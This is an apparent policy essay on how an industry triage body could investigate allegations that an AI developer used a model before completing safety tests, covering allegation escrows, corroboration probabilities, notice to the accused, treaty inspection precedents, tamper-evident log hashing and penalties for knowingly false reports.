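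Two accounts can also be partly independent. Suppose two testers at A both saw the engineers using the model and then talked it over at lunch. Each has first-hand knowledge, but the conversation may have shaped what they remember. One tester's account, with a likelihood ratio of 20, gives a probability of 51 per cent. Adding the other's would raise it to 95 per cent if the two were fully independent, but only to 81 per cent if we lowered the second ratio to 4 to account for the conversation.

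The triage body should publish a finding only when at least one record that no reporter controls supports the allegation. In theory, two fully independent insiders, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, could justify publication without any records. But if each had a ratio of 10, the probability that the allegation is true would be 84 per cent, and nobody can confidently tell a 10 from a 20. A developer couldn't escape by deleting its logs, because it would still face the separate charge for missing logs suggested earlier.

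### Allegation escrows

Some insiders will report a breach only if they know they won't be alone. An allegation escrow holds their report in confidence and releases it only when enough other people have made a matching one. Ayres and Unkovic developed the idea mainly for sexual harassment at universities, where a lone accuser often faces disbelief and retaliation, but they also suggest it for whistleblowing. An escrow also keeps people from copying each other's reports unless they collude, because they don't know whether anyone else has made one.

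The drawback is that many true reports are never released. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where each offender harasses between one and four students. Without an escrow, 10 per cent of victims complain straight away. With an escrow, 5 per cent of those victims use it instead, as do 15 per cent of the victims who would otherwise have stayed silent at first. If two matching reports trigger a release, the chance that the university investigates an offender rises from 27 to 31 per cent, but nearly 75 per cent of escrowed reports are never released. If the trigger is three reports, that share rises to 97 per cent.

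An escrow can also make things worse. Offenders with a single victim become slightly safer, because some of those victims deposit a report that will never find a match. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70 per cent of victims would complain straight away, the overall chance of an investigation fell from 94.6 to 93.8 per cent. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the inputs came from informally asking professors and students, and the model leaves out false reports.

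A skipped test differs from harassment because several people can witness the same breach. Suppose each of the dozen people at A who knew about the tests has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting. The chance of at least one report is then 72 per cent, of at least two 34 per cent, and of at least three 11 per cent. There is a 38 per cent chance that exactly one person reports, and a trigger of two would lose that person's report. To make up for this, the escrow would have to double each person's chance of reporting to about 20 per cent.

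Ayres and Unkovic would let people file directly even after they have deposited a report, which helps some lone witnesses. They also warn that authorities might start to take single complaints less seriously, so that offenders could in effect commit one offence without consequence. Delay is also unfair to the accused, because the escrow preserves the reporter's statement while A's engineers forget what they were doing in March. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting potential defendants deposit their own accounts. A's stored logs would serve much the same purpose, but only for the two years that A has to keep them.

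#### Callisto

Callisto, a service for survivors of sexual assault at American colleges, shows that people will use a matching system. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version at 13 universities, which released a report once another person had accused the same offender. The paper cites a finding that survivors who visited their university's Callisto website were five times as likely to report the assault as those who didn't. Visitors may already have been thinking of reporting, so the site probably accounts for only part of that difference.

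According to Callisto, survivors enter the current version of the matching system by giving their own contact details, the state where the assault happened, and a unique identifier for the offender, such as a phone number or social media handle. West Virginia University tells its students that after a match, a legal counsellor offers to put the survivors in touch with each other. Callisto says that it is not a reporting service and that using it sends nothing to any authority. It opened to every US college in autumn 2023 and has since found some matches between three or more survivors, according to Callisto's *Our Impact*.

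Putting witnesses in touch gives them support and lets them decide together what to do, but it also makes their later statements hard to treat as independent. An AI escrow that introduces witnesses to each other should first take a full, dated statement from each.

#### A cryptographic escrow

An insider at A might not trust any single organisation to hold a secret report. Arun and colleagues divide the job among several organisations, called escrows, so that no minority of them can read a report or find out who wrote it. Their protocol has five main steps:

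1. People prove their identity and register in advance, preferably before they have anything to report. Each receives several single-use digital keys.
2. To report, a person uses one key to submit an encrypted account, along with a scrambled description of its subject. They also choose how many matching reports there must be, counting their own, before the escrows may release it.
3. The escrows, each of which holds only a fragment of the description, jointly turn it into a code. Reports on the same subject produce the same code.
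4. The escrows release a group of matching reports once the group is big enough to satisfy everyone in it.
5. A majority of the escrows combine their fragments to recover the accounts and the authors' names, and pass them to an authority.

Suppose three people have filed matching reports and chosen thresholds of 2, 3 and 5. The escrows release nothing, because a group of three doesn't meet the threshold of 5. If a fourth person files with a threshold of 3, the escrows release the reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3 and hold the one with a threshold of 5.

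A guilty developer could file a fake report against itself to find out whether a real one exists. To discourage this, the escrows compare only reports that are waiting for the same number of further matches. If a fake report detects a real one, both are then equally likely to be revealed with their authors' names, which deters the fake report's author only if they fear exposure.

Two descriptions produce the same code only if they are identical, so "A's new model" and the model's internal name would never match. An AI version would need a fixed menu of developers, commitments and dates.

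#### How a rival can defeat the count

If the escrow doesn't check identities, B can satisfy a trigger of three by inventing three insiders. Arun and colleagues require real names, but they suggest that an employer could vouch for its own staff. B could then vouch for people who don't exist, so an independent body would have to check identities. Each person also holds several keys that the escrows can't link to one another, and the matching rule counts reports rather than people, so one employee of B could supply two of three matches. The authority would notice this once it saw the names, but by then it would also have the name of an honest insider who had asked for two other real people to report too. The identity custodian described earlier avoids this problem by giving repeat filers the same code, but it requires trusting one organisation with the names.

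Checking identities doesn't help if B recruits three real employees. In the running example, a report with a ratio of 5 followed by two prompted reports with ratios of 1.1 gives a probability of 24 per cent, but staff who treated all three as independent would calculate 87 per cent. An escrow with a trigger of three would release these reports. It would never release a lone report with a ratio of 20 from a tester at A, even though that report gives a probability of 51 per cent.

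The triage body should offer an escrow only as an option for insiders who would otherwise stay silent, and should never require a match before acting on a report. It could let insiders set a date, such as 90 days ahead, on which they will be asked whether they want to file alone. When the escrow releases a group of matched reports, staff should test them for independence as they would any other group.

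### When witnesses don't want to be alone

Even when accusers don't conspire, a rule that requires several of them can make their reports almost worthless. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, show this with a mathematical model in which a potential offender has several opportunities to break the rules, and a different witness watches each one. Witnesses want the guilty punished, but they suffer retaliation if their accusation fails. Some also have a private grudge or loyalty. Witnesses can't see each other's reports. A judge punishes the potential offender if the probability of at least one offence is high enough.

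In terms of the running case, suppose A has to complete a biology test and a hacking test, and one tester watches each. The triage body imposes a very heavy penalty if it believes that A skipped at least one of them. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. A single accusation can't be enough for the penalty. If it were, two accusations would make the penalty certain, and A would never dare to skip a test. But if A never skipped a test, the triage body would have no reason to believe any accusation. The only stable outcome is one in which A risks the penalty when both testers accuse it.
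2. Knowing this, A skips one test at most.
3. A biology tester who sees A skip the biology test realises that A probably completed the hacking test. The hacking tester will therefore probably say nothing, and the biology tester would face A's retaliation alone.
4. A biology tester who sees nothing wrong has more reason to think that A skipped the hacking test and that the other tester will accuse it. If this person has a grudge against A, it now looks safer to join in.

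Truthful witnesses therefore hold back, while spiteful ones come forward. As the penalty grows, the likelihood ratio of even two matching accusations falls towards 1, the point at which they add no information. The probability that A skips a test rises towards the threshold for punishment, which would be 90 per cent on the ladder above. In the same model with only one possible witness, a heavier penalty instead makes the accusation more informative and offences rarer.

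The result holds only if the penalty is very large compared with the gain from cheating, accusers suffer if their accusations fail, and the case rests on testimony that nobody can check. Each witness must also see a different potential offence, and the judge must add the offences together. The dozen people at A who knew about the tests don't meet the condition of seeing different offences, because they could all have seen the same engineers using the same model. Anyone who saw it would expect the others to have seen it too. Pei and Strulovici also derive the result purely from theory and don't test it on real witnesses.

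Their main remedy is to judge each alleged offence separately. In the model, this removes A's reason to ration its offences, so what one tester saw no longer affects what that tester expects from the other. The drawback is that A can escape a finding even when it very probably skipped a test. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that A skipped the biology test and, independently, an 80 per cent chance that it skipped the hacking test. The chance that it skipped at least one is 96 per cent, but neither charge reaches the 90 per cent threshold. Yet a developer with a 91 per cent chance of having skipped a single test would face a finding.

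Milder penalties can also help, because a single accusation may then be enough and witnesses have less to fear from being the only accuser. In that version of the model, fewer people break the rules, but those who do tend to commit several offences. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) also consider paying lone accusers to compensate them for retaliation. They point out that such payments invite collusion, which a regime that expects reports from rivals has more reason than most to avoid.

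Pei and Strulovici's model is also a reason for caution about escrows. They consider making reports public only if both witnesses accuse. This protects witnesses from retaliation, but it also lets people with a grudge accuse without risk, so there are fewer missed offences but more false accusations. In their model with one witness, a small penalty for failed accusations makes accusations more reliable. Releasing real names after a match, as Arun and colleagues propose, restores some of that penalty, but only for people whose reports find a match.

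A triage body can use the two approaches for different decisions. When it decides whose logs to request, it can count loosely related reports about A together, since a mistaken request does little harm. A published finding should name a specific breach and rest on evidence of that breach. If B's employee reports that A used a model before finishing its biology tests, and somebody else reports that A skipped a hacking test in May, the second report doesn't corroborate the first. To publish a finding on the first, staff would still have to show what A's engineers did between 6 and 11 March.

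## Putting the accusation to the accused developer

Developer A can probably answer in an afternoon a question the triage body couldn't answer alone in a month, because A's engineers know whether they were writing product code or helping with the tests between 6 and 11 March. But once A hears of the accusation, it can change records, agree on a story or look for the person who talked.

### When to tell the accused

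Article 22 of the EU Whistleblower Directive gives the accused, including companies, the presumption of innocence, the right to be heard and the right to see their file. It sets no deadline for an authority to tell the accused about a report, so hearing the developer before anyone decides against it is probably early enough.

The first request for A's logs looks like a routine check, so staff can delay formal notice until they have copies of the records that A could change. Waiting longer than that does more harm than good, because memories fade and an innocent company stays under suspicion.

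A might call the disguised check a trick. To meet this objection, the founding agreement can state that some apparently routine checks are prompted by reports, so that every member knows this in advance.

If A's staff are still using an untested model, the triage body should tell A immediately and ask it to restrict access. Some messages may disappear as a result, but the hashes that A deposits every day would still expose any change to its logs.

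If the logs contain nothing suspicious, A should get the same closing letter as after any other check, so it would never learn that somebody had accused it. This is a little unfair to A, but nobody has acted against it, and telling A would put the friend at risk for no benefit.

### What to tell it and what to withhold

A can't answer a vague accusation, but a precise one may reveal the source. Staff can avoid most of this problem by writing the notice from A's own records. For example, "Forty engineers used this version from 6 March, and your biology tests ended on 12 March" is precise, but both facts come from logs that A supplied. Staff should leave out anything found only in the report, such as a remark made at a meeting of four people.

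| Stage | What A learns | What the triage body withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Request for logs | A check is under way | Whether anyone filed a report |
| Formal notice | The commitment, the model, the dates and the records that suggest a breach | The report and the identity of any individual reporter |
| Interviews | The topics and the full list of people to interview | Whether any of them is a source |
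| Draft finding | The reasoning and all the evidence behind it | Parts of the report that the finding doesn't use |

If Developer B complained as a company, the formal notice should include its name. Naming B earlier would reveal the purpose of the check.

The UK drug industry's PMCPA may drop a case if the accused company can't respond without information that would identify the complainant, and the complainant refuses to share it. A triage body that can demand records should look for other evidence before dropping such a case.

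The PMCPA writes to the accused company's chief executive or equivalent. This approach also suits an accused AI developer, because its chief executive can order staff to keep their messages. The developer should give the triage body a list of everyone who sees the notice, and the founding agreement should forbid the developer from trying to identify the source.

### The reply and the case to answer

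A drug company has 15 working days to reply to a complaint, though the PMCPA can extend the deadline. The manager preparing the case then decides whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence of a possible breach to require an answer. If the complainant sends more evidence, the manager may ask the company to comment on that too.

In 2025, the PMCPA sent 119 complaints to companies and dropped 19 (16 per cent) after the companies replied. Complaints can fail at this stage because they have no connection to the UK, because the company refuses to accept the PMCPA's jurisdiction, or because there is too little evidence of a breach or of the alleged activity itself, so the 19 should not all be counted as false accusations. By late May 2026, the PMCPA had completed 72 of the 100 cases that went ahead and found a breach in 54 of those. Cases that finish early may not be typical, but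 these figures suggest that the replies remove some weak complaints without removing most of the good ones.

An AI regime could copy this sequence with two changes. Fifteen working days is reasonable for a breach that has ended but far too long for one that may be continuing. The triage body could give A 48 hours to say whether anyone is still using the model and which tests are missing, and 15 working days to respond on everything else.

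The other change is to limit who reads the reply. When the PMCPA's panel finds no breach, the complainant receives the company's original response and its enclosures. Companies can mark material as confidential and explain why, but the rule still gives a rival too much. B should get only the kind of summary described earlier.

A will probably reply that the engineers were testing, that they used a different version, that the promise didn't cover this kind of use, or that A made a mistake. Staff can check the first two claims against records. The third is a dispute about wording, which A and B could argue in writing without anyone checking the logs. Admitting a mistake would end most of the investigation, and the founding agreement could encourage this by reducing the penalty.

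### How arms control handles a rival's demand for inspection

Two arms-control treaties let one state demand an inspection of another. One requires a vote to approve the inspection, while the other lets it proceed unless a vote blocks it. These are precedents from relations between states and provide no evidence about AI developers.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

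The nuclear test-ban treaty allows an inspection only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approve it. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the accused state learns of the inspection request within six hours and then has 72 hours to explain itself. The Council decides within 96 hours of the request. Neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote under either treaty.

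| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to start one |
| An abstention helps | The accuser | The accused |
| Error the rule tolerates | Inspecting an innocent state | Missing a breach |

If both states sit on the council, 9 of the other 39 members can let a chemical inspection go ahead by not voting to stop it, while 20 of the other 49 can block a nuclear inspection by not voting for it.

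The stricter rule is easier to defend for nuclear tests, because an explosion can be detected from far away. A request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or from states' own technical equipment, so even if the vote fails, everyone has some evidence to debate. A secret chemical plant may give off no signal, and the internal use of an AI model gives off none. A presumption in favour of looking therefore suits the case of A and B better, especially because a low probability of a breach is enough to justify a request for logs.

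Neither vote would work among five developers, though. Three quarters of five rounds up to four votes, but only three members could vote once A and B had stepped aside, so the members could never stop an inspection. The test-ban proportion rounds up to three votes, so any one of the other three developers could protect A by withholding its vote. The triage body's deciders should make this decision without a vote of the members.

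It's also hard to say how well either rule works, because no state has used them in a real case. No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the chemical weapons convention took effect, and July 2025, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), a report by the OPCW, the convention's enforcement body. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so its inspectors have only held exercises. States have probably avoided challenge inspections partly because finding nothing would embarrass the accuser and let the accused claim innocence. They have preferred less formal missions, such as those the OPCW has carried out in Syria, Malaysia and the UK.

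Even a well-drafted right of inspection can fail on practical details. By May 2025, 51 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter their country, although the convention requires it. An equivalent requirement for AI would make every developer name a contact, set up a secure room and test the inspectors' access before anyone accuses it.

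An accused party may help run the institution that is examining the allegations, as Sudan now does at the OPCW. The OPCW's Executive Council is examining allegations that Sudan's army used chlorine and other chemical weapons in the civil war, and Sudan will keep its seat on the council until May 2027. Matiashe's *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* (2026) describes its failure to win another term. Some states have asked for an explanation under Article IX, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sudan's state news agency replies that a national committee has begun to verify the claims (*Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention*, allAfrica, 2026).

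Article IX bars an accused state from voting on whether to stop an inspection, but has no such rule for requests for an explanation. An AI regime should exclude the accused developer from every decision about its own case. It should also treat any internal inquiry by the developer as part of the developer's reply, and still ask for the logs.

### Checking documents that an accuser supplies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, often receives intelligence from states hostile to the country it is inspecting. In the best-known example, the US State Department publicly accused Iraq in December 2002 of trying to obtain uranium in Niger. The IAEA asked for the evidence and received copies of several letters in early February 2003.

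IAEA staff compared the letters' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The staff also put the allegation to Iraq and Niger, which both denied it. On 7 March, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

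American officials had held copies of the forged documents about Iraq and Niger since October 2002, but the IAEA needed only about a month to expose the forgery, partly with ordinary web searches. The finding did not prevent the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 or settle every claim about Iraq and Niger. The British government said it had separate intelligence, and an official review accepted this in 2004. A forged document should be disregarded as evidence, but the forgery doesn't prove that the accused is innocent.

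If B supplied a test schedule that appeared to come from A, staff could check its layout and version names against genuine schedules, and find out whether the people listed worked on the relevant team at the time. Then they would ask A for its own copy.

Some of the states that gave the IAEA documents about alleged nuclear weapons research in Iran would not let the agency give Iran copies. Iran called the documents fabrications, and in 2009 the agency reported that the restrictions made it harder to discuss the allegations with Iran in detail. A triage body should therefore accept a company's documents only if the company lets it show A whatever A needs to answer them. If showing A an insider's document would expose the insider, the body could still accept it, but use it only to decide which records to request.

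### The records that would settle the case

Staff need to establish when A finished its tests, when its engineers started using the model and what they were doing with it.

| Evidence | Points to a breach | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Test logs | The biology tests ended on 12 March | All tests on this version ended by 5 March |
| Deployment records | A manager opened the model to product teams on 6 March | Only the testing team had access |
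| Access logs | Forty engineers ran it on product work | All activity matches scheduled tests |
| Interviews | Engineers describe writing product code | Engineers describe test tasks that match the test logs |

The interviews should come last, so that staff can ask people about specific records. To protect the friend, staff should interview all dozen people who knew about the tests, separately and with the same questions, along with some of the 40 engineers. Interviewees could bring their own lawyer, but A's lawyers should stay outside. If one of them were in the room, the friend would have to either lie or reveal what they know in front of their employer.

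### Confirming dates without seeing model secrets

A's access logs may include the engineers' requests to the model, which could reveal unreleased products. But A can't simply black out the requests, because the edited file would no longer match the hash it deposited. It can solve this by calculating the daily hash differently:

1. For every log entry, A separately hashes the time, model version, user number, project and request. It first adds a random number to each, so that nobody can identify a short item by hashing guesses.
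2. A lists all these codes, hashes the list and sends the result to the triage body that day.
3. If there is an investigation, A hands over the list. It also reveals the times, versions, user numbers and projects, with their random numbers, but not the requests.
4. Staff hash the revealed items and check them against the list. They then hash the list and compare the result with the one that A deposited.

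If A had changed a date or removed an entry after the deposit, the codes wouldn't match. To identify the version, A can log a hash of the file that holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Staff can then tell whether A tested the version its engineers used, without learning anything about the weights. Even slight further training would produce a different hash, so a mismatch would need an explanation but would not prove a breach.

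To catch entries that were false from the start, staff should check the dates against records that A doesn't control, such as an outside evaluator's notes or bills from A's cloud provider.

A could also have labelled product work as testing. To check this, staff could pick 50 entries at random and read the requests on a screen at A's offices, without taking copies. If one entry in 20 were product work, they would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one such entry.

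A may still object that some of those requests are too sensitive. Both treaties let an inspected state protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, though the test-ban treaty adds that a state may not use this right to hide a violation. Under both treaties, a state that uses this right must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in another way. A could, for example, let an outside expert whom both sides accept read the sensitive entries and report only whether they were tests.

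The accused developer should also see the draft finding. The test-ban treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty, gives the inspected state 48 hours to comment on a draft report and identify unrelated information that shouldn't circulate. The final report includes the state's comments as an annex. Two days is short for a company that has to consult engineers and lawyers, and allowing five working days would do little harm once the model is no longer in use.

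### Silence while the case is open

Article 22 also requires authorities to protect the identity of the accused throughout an investigation. The triage body, A and B should follow the same rule. Confidentiality protects A from losing customers over a claim that may be false, and it makes later witnesses more useful because they can't have copied their story from the news. If an untested model is still in use and A refuses to restrict it, staff should warn the relevant regulator in confidence.

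B may leak its own complaint anyway, since a headline could hurt A more than a finding a month later. If B openly publishes the complaint, the triage body should confirm receipt and say that it has reached no conclusion. A should be free to reply publicly. If the leak is anonymous, staff should neither confirm nor deny it, as with any rumour, because confirming only the true ones would expose every case.

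In both situations, staff should secure any records they don't yet have on the same day, because A now knows what they are looking for. They should also note when the story appeared and ask anyone who comes forward later what they had read.

A leak should have consequences for B even if the complaint turns out to be true. The founding agreement could make the leak a breach in itself and end B's right to updates on the case. The leak shouldn't speed up or slow down the case, since either could reward it.

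Individuals need more freedom to speak publicly. Article 15 of the directive protects people who go public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, normally within three months. It also protects those with reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public or the destruction of evidence. The friend at A might qualify if the triage body ignored a report about a dangerous model. B couldn't use this protection for its own leak, because the directive counts only people, not companies, as reporters.

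### Correcting a cleared developer's record

Confidentiality should end when the case closes. In 2021, WADA made no announcement about the Chinese swimmers who had tested positive for a banned drug. When the story came out three years later, its decision not to appeal their clearance looked like a cover-up, even though it may have been reasonable.

The PMCPA publishes a report on every case it completes, including those in which it finds no breach. An AI regime should do the same whenever the accusation is already public. If it isn't, a notice clearing A by name would tell customers about an accusation they had never heard of, so A should choose whether to be named. The triage body could count the case in its annual totals either way.

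The wording matters because failing to prove a breach isn't the same as disproving one. If the logs show that A finished every test on 5 March and opened the model the next day, the triage body should write that A kept its promise. If staff still think there is a 60 per cent chance of a breach, that is well below what a finding requires, but calling A "cleared" would be misleading. The body could accurately write that "the evidence did not establish a breach".

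A correction should reach the people who heard the accusation. Staff should send the result to any regulator they referred the case to, and A should be able to give customers a signed copy. If B published the complaint, B should have to post the result on the same page and send it to the same journalists. The PMCPA can order a company that breaks its code to issue a corrective statement, but it ordered none for complaints received from 2022 to 2024. The founding agreement should therefore make B's correction automatic.

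The triage body also has to correct its files. Staff should mark a disproved report as disproved, so that a colleague who receives a vague tip about A next year doesn't count the old accusation as support for it. They can reopen the case if new evidence appears, such as a message showing that A switched off its logging for a weekend.

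## Penalising knowingly false reports

Staff who disprove a report about Developer A still don't know whether its author lied. An employee of Developer B who repeats a friend's garbled story can send the same text as one who made the story up. Honest people will stop reporting if the regime punishes both, but if it punishes neither, rivals can accuse each other without penalty.

### What staff have to prove

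| Report | What the reporter did | What staff must prove before imposing a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly false | Stated something they knew was untrue | The statement was false, it mattered to the case, and the reporter knew it was false when they made it |
| Reckless | Seriously doubted a statement but presented it as fact | The statement was false, and the reporter had those doubts and hid them |
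| Mistaken | Believed a false statement | No penalty |
| Unproved | Made a statement that staff can neither confirm nor disprove | No penalty |

Proving that someone lied is harder than disproving their allegation, because staff must also show that the person knew it was false. Suppose staff are 95 per cent sure that the report about A was false, and 90 per cent sure that, if it was, the employee knew. The probability of a deliberate lie is then 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent. Staff would need to be 90 per cent sure before publishing a finding against A, and the employee deserves the same threshold, which this case does not meet.

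Malice should not be a ground for penalising a report. Bigus and Momsen, in *Whistleblowing*, a survey of American and European law, list malicious, vexatious and knowingly untrue concerns as grounds for disciplining an employee. But a manager who loathes a competitor can still report a real breach by it, and of the three, only the knowingly untrue report misleads anyone.

A true allegation can also come with false evidence. If B forges an access log to support a claim that turns out to be right, the triage body should penalise B for the forgery and A for the breach.

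### What European law punishes

Article 23(2) of the EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties" for people who knowingly report or publish false information, and to provide for compensating anyone harmed as a result. It doesn't require penalties for careless reporters, or for honest ones whose reports turn out to be unfounded. National governments set the amounts, which vary widely.

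| Law | Penalty for a knowingly false report |
|---|---|
| Germany, Whistleblower Protection Act (2023) | Up to €20,000, but only for making the false information public |
| Ireland, Protected Disclosures (Amendment) Act (2022) | Up to €100,000, two years in prison, or both |
| Italy, Legislative Decree 24 (2023) | €500 to €2,500 |
| Poland, Act on the Protection of Whistleblowers (2024) | A fine, restriction of liberty or up to two years in prison |
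| Spain, Law 2/2023 | €30,001 to €300,000 for a person; €600,001 to €1 million for a company |

The German act also makes reporters pay for damage they cause through gross negligence, so a reckless reporter can owe compensation without owing a fine. Bigus and Momsen explain that in the United States, people can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. Someone who brings a false claim in bad faith may have to pay the accused's legal costs if the government didn't join the case.

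Article 23(2) covers only individuals, so it doesn't oblige any country to penalise a rival company that arranged a knowingly false report, though Spain does so anyway. A private triage body is also not the kind of authority these laws were written for, so it would need its own penalties in both the developers' founding agreement and the terms that reporters accept when they file.

### How anti-doping bodies treat liars

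Under the International Testing Agency's anti-doping policy, someone who submits "malicious or knowingly false information" loses the protection they were promised, and the agency may give their name to organisations that need to know it. This is meant to stop those organisations from pursuing a false lead, but telling them that the report was false would usually be enough. The name helps only if the same person might be giving them other false information.

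Elsewhere in the policy, reporters promise not to state anything that they "should have reasonably known" to be untrue, which covers carelessness as well as lying. The agency removes confidentiality only when a report is malicious or knowingly false, but a nervous reader of both passages could conclude that they might lose their anonymity over an honest mistake. B's employee would have reason to worry, because a more careful person might have asked the friend what A's engineers were doing before filing a report.

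UK Anti-Doping's *Whistleblower Policy* (2020) is clearer about which reports it penalises. It requires reporters to have an honest belief based on reasonable grounds, but its section on sanctions covers only reports that the whistleblower knew were false. In those cases, the agency ends its agreement with the whistleblower and may bring a disciplinary case under the rule against tampering. The threat of a disciplinary case works on athletes and coaches because anti-doping rules already bind them. Similarly, a triage body can penalise the developers that signed its founding agreement more easily than it can penalise their employees.

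### How common deliberate lies are

Surveys suggest that knowingly false reports are uncommon, though none measures them well. Whistleblower Network News' *Major Study Busts the Myth of the ‘Vengeful Whistleblower’* (2021) reports that 4 per cent of 700 German companies had received deliberately false or vengeful reports from employees, and that 90 per cent had received no malicious reports. These figures come from *Licht ins Dunkel bringen*, KPMG's study of white-collar crime.

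These figures are shares of companies rather than of reports, so a company that received one knowingly false report among a thousand counts the same as a company that received only knowingly false reports. Companies without a reporting channel would also have received few reports of any kind, and nearly a quarter of German companies had avoided setting one up because they feared a "culture of denunciation".

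EQS Group's *Companies with established whistleblowing systems are more successful in limiting financial damage* (2025) describes a newer survey of 2,200 companies by the software firm and a Swiss university. A trade journal's summary, Compliance's *Whistleblowing Report 2025* (2025), gives a higher figure for abusive reports, 12 per cent for German companies. "Abusive" here means that the reporter wanted to discredit a company or a person, so an abusive report can still be true. The same university's original study of Swiss companies, Fachhochschule Graubünden's *Whistleblowing Report 2018* (2018), described abusive reports as rare.

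Investigators can count only the lies they detect. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports are lies and investigators catch 6. The survey will then show 0.6 per cent instead of 3 per cent, and most of the other 24 lies will be counted as unproved reports. These companies are also judging accusations about themselves, and some will call an honest but awkward report malicious, which inflates the count. The surveys also don't separate out reports from rivals, who have more to gain from a lie than most employees do.

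### An experiment with unfounded reports

A laboratory avoids the counting problem, because the experimenters know who is guilty. At the University of Hamburg, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, had 600 people, nearly all of them students, play a game for 30 rounds in groups of four that changed every round:

1. An employer could break a fictitious law and gain 50 points. This cost a third party 70 points, or 50 if the offence came to light.
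2. An employee who knew what the employer had done could ask a prosecutor to investigate.
3. The prosecutor, who saw only whether a report had arrived, decided whether to investigate. In most versions an investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points.
4. The employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing, unless the employee had legal protection.

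In each round, an employee had a 50% chance of being less productive than a replacement. Employers wanted to dismiss the less productive employees, who could keep their jobs only by gaining protection. This gave those employees a reason to report innocent employers.

The six versions of the game differed mainly in who received protection. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for less productive employees or their employers, and the second is for more productive ones.

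| Who received protection | Would report a guilty employer | Would report an innocent employer | Reports investigated | Employers who broke the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 93% | 38% / 42% |
| Everyone who reported | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 65% | 39% / 56% |
| Reporters whose report led to an investigation | 90% / 81% | 72% / 27% | 79% | 31% / 56% |
| The same, but each investigation cost the employer 10 points | 95% / 85% | 72% / 31% | 74% | 33% / 57% |
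| Reporters whom an investigation proved right | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 79% | 20% / 46% |
| The same, but investigations missed 30% of offences | 86% / 76% | 22% / 17% | 73% | 32% / 65% |

Protecting everyone who reported brought in more true reports and far more unfounded ones. When nobody had protection, a report was 3.8 times as likely after an offence as without one, if we weight both kinds of employee equally. This ratio fell to 1.6 with automatic protection and rose to 7.2 when protection depended on the report being right.

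The prosecutors lost 20 points if they investigated and found no offence, and missing an offence left them 10 points worse off than finding it. By the formula for corroboration thresholds, a selfish prosecutor should investigate only if the chance of an offence is above 20/30, or 67 per cent. Without protection, 71 per cent of reports concerned real offences, so investigating was worthwhile. With automatic protection the figure was 58 per cent, below the threshold, and prosecutors responded by ignoring about a third of reports. Those who still investigated tended to have shared money generously in a separate game.

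As a result, automatic protection didn't reduce offences. The apparent rise from 42 to 56 per cent among employers of productive staff could be chance. Protecting only reporters who proved right worked better than automatic protection. Among employers of less productive staff, the offence rate was 20 per cent, compared with 39 per cent under automatic protection. But chance could explain the difference between 20 per cent and the 38 per cent without any protection.

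Some people filed unfounded reports even though employers dismissed only about 1 per cent of productive employees who didn't report. Under automatic protection, 10 of the 44 people who played a productive employee with an innocent employer always reported. On average, these 10 were more risk-averse than the 16 who never reported, and they seem to have treated a false report as insurance with little downside. Deducting 10 points from the employer for each investigation didn't discourage such reports.

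In *Whistle-Blower Protection*, an earlier version of the paper, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) give the same main results but draw a bolder conclusion. They call the unfounded reports "fraudulent claims" and argue that stricter conditions for protection lead to better outcomes. In the 2018 version, they call these reports "non-meritorious" and say they are not recommending the strictest rule as policy, because real whistleblowers may wait a long time for a court to confirm an offence, and the court may get it wrong. The later position is more convincing, because more employers broke the law when investigations missed 30 per cent of offences than when investigations were perfect.

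Another experiment at Hamburg, with 147 students, had a better result for deterrence. Every report automatically led to an investigation, and employees could receive immunity from losing money to their manager, anonymity until the manager had decided whether to cooperate with them, or both. The share of employees willing to report an innocent manager rose from 13 per cent with neither protection to 54 per cent with both, but the share willing to report real embezzlement also rose, from 72 to 89 per cent. Managers seem to have anticipated this, and embezzlement fell from 41 to 8 per cent. Trust suffered, however. Among managers facing anonymous reports, adding immunity halved the share who cooperated with their employee, from 34 to 17 per cent.

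The two experiments suggest that unfounded reports do the most damage when they give investigators a reason to stop looking. This is another argument for routine, low-effort checks of A's logs, which staff can do even when they have little faith in a report.

### Why rivals are different

The players in these experiments had a few euros at stake and met new partners every round, so they had no reputation to protect. The employees who lied also did so to protect their jobs or pay. As a rival, B doesn't need protection from A, but it can profit from the investigation itself, the delay or the headlines. Making protection harder to get would therefore silence insiders at A without deterring B. A company can also forge documents, recruit several reporters and plan for months, which no player in the game could do.

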